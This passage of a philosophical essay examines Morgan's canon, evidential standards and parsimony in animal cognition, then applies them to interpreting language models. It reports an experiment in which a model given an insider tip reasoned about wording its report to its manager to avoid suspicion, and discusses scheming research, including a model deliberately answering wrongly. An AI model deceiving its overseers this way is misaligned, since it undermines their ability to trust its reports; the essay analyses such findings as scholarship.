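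Philosophers also use "evidentialism" for a general theory of justification, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman defended in 1985. On that theory, whether someone is justified in believing something, on any subject, depends entirely on how well the belief fits their evidence. Fitzpatrick's rule covers only what researchers should endorse when cognitive explanations of an animal's behaviour compete, so people who reject the general theory can still follow the rule. For example, someone might think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no evidence to cite, and also think that scientists should cite evidence before endorsing an explanation in print.

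Evidentialism forbids endorsing an explanation without any reason to prefer it, but doesn't specify how strong the reason has to be. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of an explanation is some reason to prefer it. Two researchers could both follow Evidentialism while one endorses an explanation at a ratio of 3 and the other waits for 30.

### His case against the four readings

The Prohibitive Canon forbids explaining animal behaviour by mental states at all. In a 1943 textbook, C. R. Griffith advised experimenters to appeal to the situation, the behaviour and the mechanisms behind it, and not to a mind. More recently, the psychologist Clive Wynne has defended a similar view. Fitzpatrick objects that rejecting such explanations as anthropomorphic begs the question, because it assumes that only humans have the mental states in question. Brian Keeley makes a related distinction. Attributing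 a soul to a dog must be a mistake if only humans can have souls, but one has to examine the dog to find out whether attributing insight to it is a mistake.

Defenders of the ban reply that mental states are unobservable, or that we can't describe them without relying on human language and concepts. Fitzpatrick answers that physicists posit unobservable things such as quarks, and define them by what they do. Psychologists can define mental states the same way. For example, they can define a kind of episodic memory in scrub jays as the capacity to store and use information about what happened, where and when. This definition is testable. Jays that remember when they hid a worm should avoid looking for it after it has had time to spoil, and they do.

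This is a good answer to a complete ban, but defining a mental state by its function can also make the attribution less interesting. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, point out that a bird could remember what it hid, where and when without being able to relive the event. Plastic Caching, the associative model of food-storing birds, tracks all three. So the jays' success with worms establishes that they have this kind of memory, but not the experience of remembering that made episodic memory interesting.

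Fitzpatrick has several objections to the Conservative Canon. He quotes the psychologists Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall (2006), who wrote that without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume that it has not" been used. Besides the objections from ties, simplicity and rarity discussed earlier, he argues that the rule harms research. His main examples are Gallistel's work on learning and Karl von Frisch's work on bees.

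Fitzpatrick asks how psychologists could have overlooked the failures that Gallistel finds in associative models of conditioning. Experimenters who study clever behaviour design controls to exclude associative learning, and if they can't exclude it, they accept it by default. They rarely scrutinise an explanation accepted this way, so people came to assume that association could explain a very wide range of behaviour with little cognitive sophistication. This process is plausible whether or not Gallistel is right about conditioning. But the remedy is to test associative models as severely as their rivals, which a follower of the Conservative Canon could also do.

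Von Frisch proposed that honeybees communicate where food is and how good it is. He took decades to establish this, and throughout that time lower explanations were available, such as that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that nobody would have discovered the dance language if von Frisch had accepted the lowest explanation available at the start.

The example shows that a higher explanation can be worth pursuing long before anyone can establish it. It less clearly counts against the Conservative Canon, because someone can accept one hypothesis provisionally while investigating another. Under Evidentialism, von Frisch also could not have endorsed the dance language in the early years, but he would have kept the question open. Under the Conservative Canon, he would have believed that bees don't communicate in this way, which would have given him little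 reason to spend decades looking for evidence that they do.

The Restraining Canon seems more reasonable to Fitzpatrick, and he suspects that many people who state the Conservative version really mean this one. His first objection is to its strictest form, which lets researchers accept a higher explanation only if no lower one is possible. However well scientists design their experiments, they can almost never rule out every alternative, and at best can make the alternatives comparatively implausible. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* compares this rule to a biologist's refusal to accept any other explanation of a trait until every plausible explanation involving natural selection has been excluded. Followed strictly, that policy would keep the biologist from recognising a by-product of evolution, however good the evidence.

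The second objection is that the Restraining Canon puts a burden only on higher explanations. But a psychologist who concludes that an animal merely forms associations may also have failed to consider the alternatives. The objection applies even to a mild form of the rule, since a mild burden can still be one-sided.

Fitzpatrick objects less strongly to the Cautionary Canon, which is only a reminder of past mistakes. He agrees that students should learn about Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. But they rarely hear similar warnings about researchers who underestimated animals, and he thinks this omission has damaged the field. Teaching the long neglect of the bee dance alongside Clever Hans would meet this objection.

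### What the defenders can still say

The psychologist Karin-D'Arcy argued in 2005 that the canon "forces one to dig deeper when designing experiments and devising theories". Research on scrub jays shows what digging deeper can achieve. Jays that have hidden food in front of other jays often come back later and move it in private. They may understand that the onlookers intend to steal the food, or they may have learned to associate onlookers with theft. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that the presence of other birds causes stress, which makes a jay hide food more often. They built a simulated bird that worked this way, and its behaviour matched that of real birds in the laboratory. Someone satisfied with either earlier explanation would have had no reason to build the simulation.

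Fitzpatrick replies that researchers need pressure in both directions. He is right that Karin-D'Arcy's argument doesn't require the pressure to go only one way. A rule requiring researchers to consider a rival to whichever explanation they favour would also have led to the stress model, which is a rival to both the associative account and mindreading. The canon might still motivate researchers better in practice if they find "rule out association" easier to follow than "consider all alternatives", but nobody seems to have compared the two.

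Cecilia Heyes offers a more limited defence in a 2012 paper subtitled "A qualified defence of associative learning". She defends associative explanations as serious candidates, but not a general rule favouring them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites her in support of using the canon only where there is good reason to think the animal has the simpler capacity. Associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If a species is known to learn this way, it makes sense to test an associative explanation before inferring metacognition or causal reasoning.

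This is good advice, and it also follows from Evidentialism, because researchers have to compare their favoured explanation with any associative alternative that has independent support. In 2006, Heyes and the philosopher David Papineau also urged researchers to look for specific explanations of how animals do specific things, instead of asking whether animals have a general form of rationality that contrasts with association. On that approach, calling an explanation "associative" is no longer a judgment about the animal's intelligence. Dacey thinks the term is so abstract that many different cognitive mechanisms could implement an association, which means an associative explanation and a cognitive one may both be true.

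The philosopher Tobias Starzak goes further than Heyes and suggests replacing Morgan's canon with more general principles that all sciences share. In *Interpretations without justification*, a commentary on the Starzak paper it is named after, Mercado (2016) remarks that some comparative psychologists may be surprised to learn that philosophers consider the canon illegitimate. He cites a description of the canon as "the most awesome weapon in animal psychology". He also observes that when psychologists call a process more sophisticated, they typically mean that it is evident in adult humans.

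That observation suggests a reply to Starzak. If the canon is a rule about human-like processes, it deals with a problem that chemists and geologists don't have, and general principles may not be enough. Medical researchers use placebo controls because patients often feel better after any treatment. These controls remove a known source of error without favoring either conclusion about whether the drug works. Comparative psychologists can use similar safeguards, such as scoring videos without knowing which condition the animal was in.

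The best argument for caution may be that the behavioural evidence is often weak. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and Starzak and Russell Gray note that people can devise an associative explanation after the fact for any result. Samples are also small. When attempts to replicate a study of chimpanzee mindreading fail, researchers regularly blame changes in the experimental setting. They may be right, but blaming the setting makes it hard for a failed replication to count against the hypothesis.

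Unpublished results make the problem worse. Farrar and colleagues' respondents had published, or expected to publish, a median of 80 per cent of their studies, and 29 gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing. Suppose an animal with some capacity passes a test half the time and an animal without it passes 1 time in 20. A pass then favours the capacity by a factor of 10. Now suppose researchers publish every pass but only one failure in five. Among published studies, 83 per cent would report a pass if the species had the capacity, and 21 per cent would if it didn't. A published pass would therefore favour the capacity by a factor of only 4. A published failure would favour the absence of the capacity by a factor of 4.75, compared with 1.9 if researchers published everything.

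If this is how researchers publish, readers should be more sceptical of reported successes than the reports alone would suggest. This adjustment gives defenders of the canon much of what they want in such cases. But it comes from facts about publication, which count as evidence on Fitzpatrick's broad view, and it would shrink if journals published more failures. The journal *Animal Behavior and Cognition* has committed to publishing preregistered studies whatever their results. Researchers fix the methods and analysis of these studies in advance. Weak evidence for the higher explanation is also no reason to accept the lower one, since the evidence for that may be just as weak.

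### Opposed biases in one community

A field may reach the right answer even if its individual researchers are not neutral. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy*, a philosophical paper that classes Morgan's canon as a principle biased against human-like explanations, argues that a research community benefits most when biased principles compete. Psychologists then have reason to follow whichever principle fits their hunches about the outcome of the debate. For example, a psychologist who suspects that chimpanzees read minds can look for an experiment that would reveal it, while a colleague who doubts it can look for a confound.

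Research on mindreading has partly worked like this. The sceptics Povinelli and Vonk described a test with coloured buckets that they thought could convince them. Karg and colleagues later ran related tests with masks and lids, and critics then looked for ways to explain the results without mindreading. Each side had an incentive to find problems the other might have missed.

Competition between advocates of higher and lower explanations requires a fair number of people on each side. If nearly everyone follows the canon, lower explanations will face little opposition, and a newcomer could contribute more by looking for evidence of higher processes. Both sides must also agree on what would settle the dispute. Lawyers can argue for one side because an impartial judge and jury decide the case, but the psychologists who advocate a hypothesis also review papers, write textbooks and decide what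 to believe. So although competition is a good reason to let hunches guide which hypotheses people pursue, they still need a rule that treats both sides alike when they judge the results.

### What comparative psychologists think

Criticism of the canon depends partly on how psychologists use it, and for a long time philosophers had little evidence of this beyond published remarks. The main source is now *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, a 2025 survey by Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, who asked more than 200 comparative psychologists about the canon and the distinction between associative and cognitive processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the study as qualitative. An article on computational modelling by three of the same researchers mentions 319 participants in what was probably an earlier report of the same survey. Of these,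 75 (23.5 per cent) used computational modelling in their work.

Parsimony was the dominant interpretation of the canon among the survey's respondents, so the critics' arguments about simplicity address a view that psychologists actually hold. But the respondents did not appear to share the assumption, common in the literature, that the canon draws a line between associative and cognitive explanations. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same journal issue, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past.

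*The hidden side of animal cognition research*, the 2021 survey of 210 researchers, gives a similar impression. Over 70 per cent somewhat or strongly agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. But many of those who commented recognised that it is ambiguous, or warned against applying it blindly. Most of those who defended it were defending a principle they associated with it, such as parsimony or attention to evolutionary history.

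The surveys don't show that 70 per cent of researchers hold the Conservative Canon, because someone who always tests for associative learning, and suspends judgement when the test is inconclusive, could also call the canon important. Fitzpatrick expected something like this, since he thinks that many people who state the Conservative Canon don't follow it. Researchers could learn more by describing an experiment whose results fit a higher and a lower explanation equally well, and asking respondents whether they would accept the lower one, reject the higher one or leave the matter open. The existing surveys suggest that the strict form of the canon is less common than its critics sometimes imply, but not that it is rare, and Carruthers, and Wasserman and Zentall, did state it in print.

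### Unequal costs of error

A defender might grant that the evidence should be weighed evenly and still argue that one mistake is worse than the other. Doctors reason this way when they give a cheap, harmless treatment to someone who probably isn't ill. Mistakes about animals can also have very different consequences. In December 2013 a group of lawyers, scientists and policy experts petitioned a New York court on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee seen living alone in a dark shed. They argued that chimpanzees have cognitive abilities that make solitary confinement harmful to them. Tommy would suffer if the court wrongly rejected this claim, whereas wrongly accepting it would put somebody to needless trouble.

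Let p be the probability that an animal has the capacity that makes isolation harmful. Let h be the harm if it has the capacity and nobody acts, and c the cost of acting needlessly if it lacks it. If acting prevents the harm, we should act when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (c + h). If the harm is nine times as bad as the needless cost, we should act whenever p is above 0.1. If it is only twice as bad, p has to be above a third. For an animal with a p of 0.2, we should act in the first case but not in the second. The probability is 0.2 in both cases, and changing the costs gives nobody a reason to revise it.

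The philosopher Jonathan Birch applies similar reasoning to what scientists should accept. In 2018 he proposed that, when a clear policy decision is at stake, an animal welfare scientist should accept that a species has a mental state if and only if affirming it has better expected consequences for welfare than not affirming it. If accepting a hypothesis means treating it as true for the policy decision, a scientist could reasonably accept one with a probability of 0.2. But it would be misleading to report that the evidence favours that hypothesis. Birch's criterion and Evidentialism need not conflict if scientists make clear whether they are accepting a hypothesis for policy or reporting what the evidence favours.

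The harm that each kind of error would do can also help decide how much evidence to require before publishing, which Evidentialism leaves open. Suppose a false report of insight in crows would attract wide publicity and waste years of research, while a missed discovery would probably come to light in the next study. It would then be reasonable to demand a higher likelihood ratio before announcing insight than before announcing an associative explanation. This is a better argument for a one-sided burden of proof than any argument from simplicity. But which explanation bears the burden depends on which error would do more harm, and in Tommy's case that favours requiring less evidence for the higher capacity.

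People who agree that the consequences of a mistake should affect the standard of evidence still disagree about where to set it. In 2017 Birch proposed protecting an order of animals as sentient, or capable of feeling, if there was at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. Michael Woodruff objected that this was too weak and that several independent indicators were needed, partly because of the consequences of a mistake and partly because of doubts about how far a single indicator can be trusted. Rachael Brown thought the standard could be too strong, because several weak lines of evidence may all favour sentience without any of them being statistically significant. Her concern is about evidence, since four independent observations that each favour sentience by a factor of 2 together favour it by a factor of 16.

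## Does parsimony favour deflationary readings of language models?

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable parameters. It takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on an enormous amount of human writing, changing its parameters slightly at each step to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it further, for example to give answers that people rate highly.

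Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe an experiment whose result is open to several readings. Researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, pressed it to make money and passed it an insider tip. When the model later had to report to its manager, it sometimes wrote, in the working that it produces before an answer, that it couldn't admit to using inside information and would word its reply to avoid suspicion. There are at least four ways to explain this:

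- **Recall.** The model reproduced a passage from its training text, perhaps from a story about a guilty trader.
- **Shallow pattern use.** In human writing, evasive words often follow wrongdoing and a question from the boss. The model continued that pattern without representing what the manager would believe.
- **Role-play.** The model wrote what a trader in this situation would write, with no aim of its own to deceive anyone.
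- **Belief and intention.** The model represented the trade as illegal and chose its words to keep the manager from finding out.

Some of these explanations can be true together. A person who recites a memorised excuse may still mean to deceive. So recall and shallow pattern use rule out an intention to deceive only if we add that nothing else was going on, just as association rules out insight only if we add that Tony didn't understand the latch. Role-play does rule out an intention to deceive on the model's part, but it is compatible with beliefs, since an actor who improvises a crooked trader has to keep track of what the manager knows.

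Role-play isn't always the lower reading either. On Dennett's scale, an intention to keep a manager from believing something is second-order because it is about a belief, so representing a trader who has that intention is third-order. The principle of conservatism would then favour real deceit over role-play of this kind. People who suggest role-play as the cautious reading probably don't intend that result.

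A language model's reply alone can't settle whether a deflationary reading of it is correct. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, compare two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who sees only the discount can't tell which method produced it.

### "It is only predicting the next word"

Each of the four readings describes a way of predicting the next word, so the claim that the model is only predicting the next word doesn't compete with any of them, though many people would add it as a fifth reading. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system could model some cognitive capacity simply because one can describe its operations as statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction.

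*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) similarly argues that a thermostat's response to temperature is real and reproducible, even if an objector can explain it by saying that the thermostat is "just" a strip of two metals. This is a good defence of claims about behaviour, which is all the paper uses it for. It gives no reason to credit a model with beliefs, since thermostats respond reliably and have none.

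Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who reduce a model to next-word prediction don't go further and call it a number cruncher. The natural answer is that developers optimised the network to predict words, so that is its function. But a product's function can change when its maker reworks it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker added colours and moulds for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker hasn't reworked it for that purpose. Grzankowski and his co-authors think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

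This is a reasonable answer to the word "only", but it concerns what a model is for. A model optimised to give advice could still do so by using shallow patterns.

Their other argument is that next-word prediction doesn't explain what a particular model is good at. Suppose one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next word, so this can't explain why the first answers well about 1970s pitchers and badly about whisking eggs. They compare the claim that models only predict the next word to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. The first advocate of that view was George Williams, the biologist who cited Morgan's canon in support of his account of musk oxen.

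Next-word prediction can sometimes explain something specific. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase, roughly how developers train a model and how the trained model writes. It then attributes one kind of failure to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer, the type of network that most language models use. This claim is informative because one could test it by training the same type of network on a different objective and seeing whether the failure goes away.

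### Two ways to debunk a mind

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two general strategies for arguing that a model's behaviour is no sign of a mind. One, which they call the etiological strategy, appeals to how the behaviour came about. In its most common form, a critic argues that a model's training already explains what it writes, so we don't need beliefs or reasoning to explain it.

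The parsimony argument works only if the explanation from training competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. Often the two are compatible. Most people think that a person's reasons and the activity of their neurons can both explain the same action. Similarly, predicting the word that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-word problem and a logic problem. Text of every kind contains many such problems, and a network might learn to reason because reasoning helps it predict the text.

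The training objective specifies what developers rewarded, but the dispute is about what the network learned that earned the reward. A student who wants to pass an exam may memorise old answers or come to understand the subject, and we can't tell which she did just from knowing that she wants to pass. "Trained to predict text" is therefore a composite hypothesis that covers recall, shallow patterns and general rules.

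The explanation from training must also be the better of the two. Critics usually say it is better because it adds no mental states and so is more parsimonious. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that parsimony settles the choice only if all else is equal, and here it isn't, because the explanation from training fits whatever the model writes. Suppose a model passes a Sally-Anne task, a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. If the model passed because it has a theory of mind, it should also do well on quite different stories about false beliefs. The explanation from training gives no reason to expect success or failure on those stories.

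A critic might answer that the deflationary view does predict that the model will fail when someone changes the story slightly. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues say that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. They are right, but their reply does not refute that hypothesis. Superficial pattern matching is a real rival to the hypothesis that the model has a theory of mind, and a critic would do better to defend it directly.

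They concede that training does compete with the mental explanation in some cases. People describe their pains and pleasures in the text models learn from, so a model would probably write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so this concession supports suspending judgment more than denying that the model feels anything.

Other critics argue that a model's history makes a mental explanation impossible. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text lacks communicative intent because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a network could learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or while learning which answers they prefer. There is also disagreement about what kind of history a system needs in order to understand.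 These objections are enough to block the claim of impossibility, but the fact that a model could learn about intentions is not evidence that any given model has.

The robustness strategy starts from brittle performance. If a model passes one version of a task but fails another that calls for the same capacity, we should be less confident that the capacity explains its success. Similarly, if a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor begins to suspect that the student memorised the answers.

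Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but give several reasons to apply it carefully. A model can have a capacity and still fail a task because something else interferes. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", but the network may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People also make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. It is also unclear how different a new task must be before success on it counts as more than memory, or how closely a model's errors must resemble ours before we credit it with the same capacity.

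Some of these excuses are better supported than others. The explanation of the strawberry error has independent support, because developers know how their models divide words into tokens. An explanation invented only after a failure deserves more suspicion, as it does when researchers blame a failed chimpanzee experiment on the layout of the cages.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues therefore defend a "modest inflationism". They accept the common habit of attributing beliefs and desires to models as a starting point that evidence can overturn, provided that "belief" means something undemanding, such as an internal state that represents a fact and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness. But this default, like the Conservative Canon, settles a tie without evidence.

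### The case for deflation

*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) takes a bluntly deflationary position: a model, unlike a person, has no communicative intent, opinions or beliefs, and "just models a distribution of token sequences". Taken as an argument, this assumes that modelling the sequences rules out having beliefs. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend the deflationary position more fully in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They describe models as having a stochastic core, meaning that they generate text from learned probabilities, and as only appearing to reason to the best explanation.

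One of their examples is a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick oil, then gives the battery as the more likely cause. A mechanic would say much the same after weighing the possibilities. But people have written countless explanations of this form, and a network that had learned the form would produce it whether or not it weighed anything. This may be the best deflationary argument, and it doesn't depend on parsimony. It gives a reason to think that an answer would be about equally likely to look reasoned on either reading, so that looking reasoned is by itself weak evidence.

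They also argue that models propose explanations without checking them. A model may invent a source because an answer with a source is the kind of text that tends to come next. Unless developers connect the model to a search engine or another tool, it can't check what it writes against the world. This is a serious limitation, but it bears more on whether a model's conclusions are reliable than on whether it reasons, since a person who can't check their conclusions could also reason well and be wrong.

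The argument is weaker where Floridi and colleagues discuss success. They suggest that a model that outperforms people on a reasoning test may have seen many similar problems, but they take failure on a reworded problem to show that the model never grasped the reasoning. As with Povinelli's blindfold test, such failures can count against reasoning only if success would have counted in its favour. They do predict that models will falter on truly novel problems. However, they discuss models only up to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and later models solve many problems that those could not, so the failures they list are a poor guide to current systems.

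They also consider models that write out hidden working before answering, and think this changes nothing fundamental because the working consists of predicted tokens too. That is true of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain what the steps contribute if they lead the model to a correct answer it would otherwise have missed.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, make a more methodological case. They examine research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously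 prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

In their view, scheming research has similar faults. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and describes results in terms of what models "know" or "want". They also cite a principle of parsimony much like Morgan's canon. But Terrace didn't need that principle, because his counts of signs and the recordings he watched favoured the lower explanation, much as Morgan's record of Tony's fumbling did.

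The alternative to scheming that Summerfield and colleagues propose most often is that the model is following instructions. In one study, experimenters told a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might give away dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that we would expect this from any model that follows instructions. The objection is good, but following this instruction is not a lower process than scheming, because the model has to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones and give a wrong answer where it would otherwise have given the right one. The two explanations differ over where the goal came from. An experimenter can investigate that by removing the instruction, but ranking processes from lower to higher would not help.

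They treat role-play in a similar way. An accomplished actor can play a gangster convincingly, and improvise new scenes, without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. So a model's conduct in a fictional company may not predict its conduct elsewhere. That warning is fair, but the comparison is less reassuring if the model can't tell fiction from reality, or if people give it real work that resembles the story.

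Summerfield and colleagues say they don't mean to dismiss scheming or the risks of AI, and they grant that models differ from apes in that their abilities are growing fast. They reject the suggestion that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. As in the case of the chimpanzee Tommy, high stakes can justify precautions even when scheming is improbable, but they don't make it more likely.

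### Which defences of the canon carry over?

None of these authors asks whether the traditional defences of Morgan's canon would apply to language models. One can work out an answer from their findings and those of others, but that answer goes beyond what they claim.

De Waal's argument from common ancestry for higher explanations in apes does not apply to language models, because models and humans share no ancestor that could have passed a trait to both. Models are instead trained on text written by people with beliefs, and they might learn from it only the results of those people's thinking or also something of how they think. A model's writing would resemble ours either way, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of human-like thinking than it would be in a chimpanzee, which has not learned from human text.

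Morgan's own argument from natural selection is also weak for language models, because it depends on faculties evolving one at a time. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, and nothing requires simple abilities to be complete before others begin. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber see a close formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards good responses. Rewarded responses gain weight in the network, just as successful types become more numerous in a population. But that link concerns which responses become common, and a response can become common whether a lower or a higher process produces it.

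Measurements of storage capacity, rather than parsimony, give some reason to doubt recall as a general explanation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If their figure applies to a network of that size, which is larger than any they trained for the study, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 2,000 of its training text. Even if the text were compressed tenfold, only about half a per cent of it would fit. A famous speech may well be in that half per cent, but most of what the model writes can't be a copy. This doesn't count against explanations based on shallow patterns, since patterns take up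 far less room than the text they come from.

Memorising can also take more parameters than a general solution. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers there are 12,656 division problems, and the networks trained on half of them. Storing those 6,328 answers as if they were random takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye's networks could hold about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising would need roughly 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that mastered the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, and they also got nearly all of the unseen half right, so they had found a solution more compact than the list of answers.

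Somewhat larger networks had room to memorise but still learned the rule without delay. Even larger ones memorised the training problems first and learned the rule later. If a general rule is "higher" than a list of answers, the smaller networks acquired the higher solution without first acquiring the lower one, contrary to what Morgan assumed about faculties. However, modular division is a tiny task with an exact rule, and general rules may not have such a clear advantage in everyday language.

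These results don't make parsimony an argument for the mental reading. Sober's use of model selection involves counting the adjustable parameters in a scientist's explanation. A network has the same number of parameters whether it has memorised the answers or learned the rule, so counting the network's parameters can't distinguish the two. Researchers can still compare explanations of a model's choices in Sober's way. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this by fitting rival accounts of how models play simple games, only some of which include beliefs about the opponent.

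The number of parameters may not even be a good guide to overfitting in very large networks. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) show curves fitted to noisy data from a cubic equation. The cubic curve predicts well and a curve of degree twenty predicts badly, as the usual warning about overfitting would suggest. But a curve of degree one thousand also predicts well. The fitting method seems to steer such flexible models towards smooth solutions, so Dubova and colleagues suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process, including training, rather than the model alone.

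Dubova and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of parsimony that people often confuse. An explanation is parsimonious by components if it has few parts, and parsimonious by constraints if it is compatible with few possible results. "It only predicts the next word" does very well on components, because it has just one, but as badly as possible on constraints, because it is compatible with any text. The hypothesis that a model has a general theory of mind has more parts but rules out more results, such as passing one Sally-Anne story and failing most others. The two kinds of parsimony therefore favour opposite readings, so anyone who appeals to parsimony has to say which kind they mean. Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide in science.

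The defence from anthropomorphism carries over best. Before language models, only people could hold extended and fitting conversations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Descartes thought the apt use of words in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and it argues that fluent text strongly invites readers to assume a mind behind it. Experts are susceptible too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so.

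This is a good reason to discount the impression that a chatbot understands, and it weakens the case for starting from the common habit of crediting models with beliefs. But, as with animals, discounting the impression entirely only restores a tie between the deflationary reading and its rival. We would need further evidence to conclude that the model in the trading experiment had no intention to deceive.

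## What evidence would separate rival readings of a language model?

To choose between a deflationary reading of a model and its rival, we need results that are more probable on one reading than on the other. Researchers have looked for such results mostly with false-belief tests, which check whether a subject tracks what somebody wrongly believes. In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, so Sally will look for it in the basket. A model that answers "the basket" may have tracked Sally's belief, or it may have matched the story to others in its training text, which probably contains many stories in which the absent character looks in the old place.

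An altered item changes the story so that the familiar ending is wrong. For example, Sally might leave the room but watch Anne through a glass door, so she will look in the box. The table applies the law of likelihood to both kinds of item with invented probabilities.

| Result | Probability if the model tracks beliefs | Probability if it matches familiar text | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
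| Passes a standard item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 for tracking beliefs |
| Fails a standard item | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 for matching text |
| Passes an altered item | 0.85 | 0.2 | 4.3 for tracking beliefs |
| Fails an altered item | 0.15 | 0.8 | 5.3 for matching text |

With these numbers, it would take 13 passes on independent standard items to provide as much evidence as one pass on an altered item. But altered items are not always independent. A model that has learned a rule about glass doors will pass every glass-door story, so ten such passes may provide little more evidence than one.

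### Human text as a confound

Standard items are weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs, because a model that only matches text would usually pass them too, having been trained on human writing that includes thousands of similar stories. A young child who can't track beliefs hasn't read those stories and might pass only 3 times in 10. Suppose a child or model that can track beliefs passes 9 times in 10, and a model that only matches text passes about 8 times in 10. A pass then favours belief-tracking by a factor of 3 for the child but only about 1.1 for the model.

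Human-like mistakes also lose value as evidence, because a model can learn our errors from our writing along with our correct answers. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, found a possible case. People are more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when a passage ends with what the character "thinks" than when it ends with where the character looks. Language models have the same bias, and the size of the human effect is well within the range found across models. The bias could come from the way people use the word "thinks", so a model that shares it need not follow beliefs as we do.

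### New passages and altered stories

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with public parameters on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character sees the move in only half of the passages. The researchers also varied which place was mentioned first and which last. A model would be right half the time if it always chose the original place, which is the right answer in the classic story, or if it always chose the place mentioned first. The passages were written from scratch for a 2023 study, so the model in that study was unlikely to have seen them.

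Fourteen of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right place in 74.5 per cent of passages, and the average across models was 56.4 per cent. The 613 human participants were right about 82.7 per cent of the time. Neither simple rule easily explains the best scores, but most models gave little sign of tracking anything. The models were small by current standards, and accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, so the study is a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

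The dispute over altered items began in 2023. Michal Kosinski had found that GPT-3.5 passed 93 per cent of false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Tomer Ullman replied with small changes to the stories. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original story and failed the changed one. Those failures were good evidence that GPT-3.5 was matching text, but they are weak evidence about models released since.

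Published alterations also become less useful over time. Ullman's transparent bag has been online since 2023, and later models may have been trained on text about it. If this training raises a text-matching model's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.7, the likelihood ratio for a pass falls from 4.3 to 1.2. Researchers therefore need to keep writing new alterations or generate them by program.

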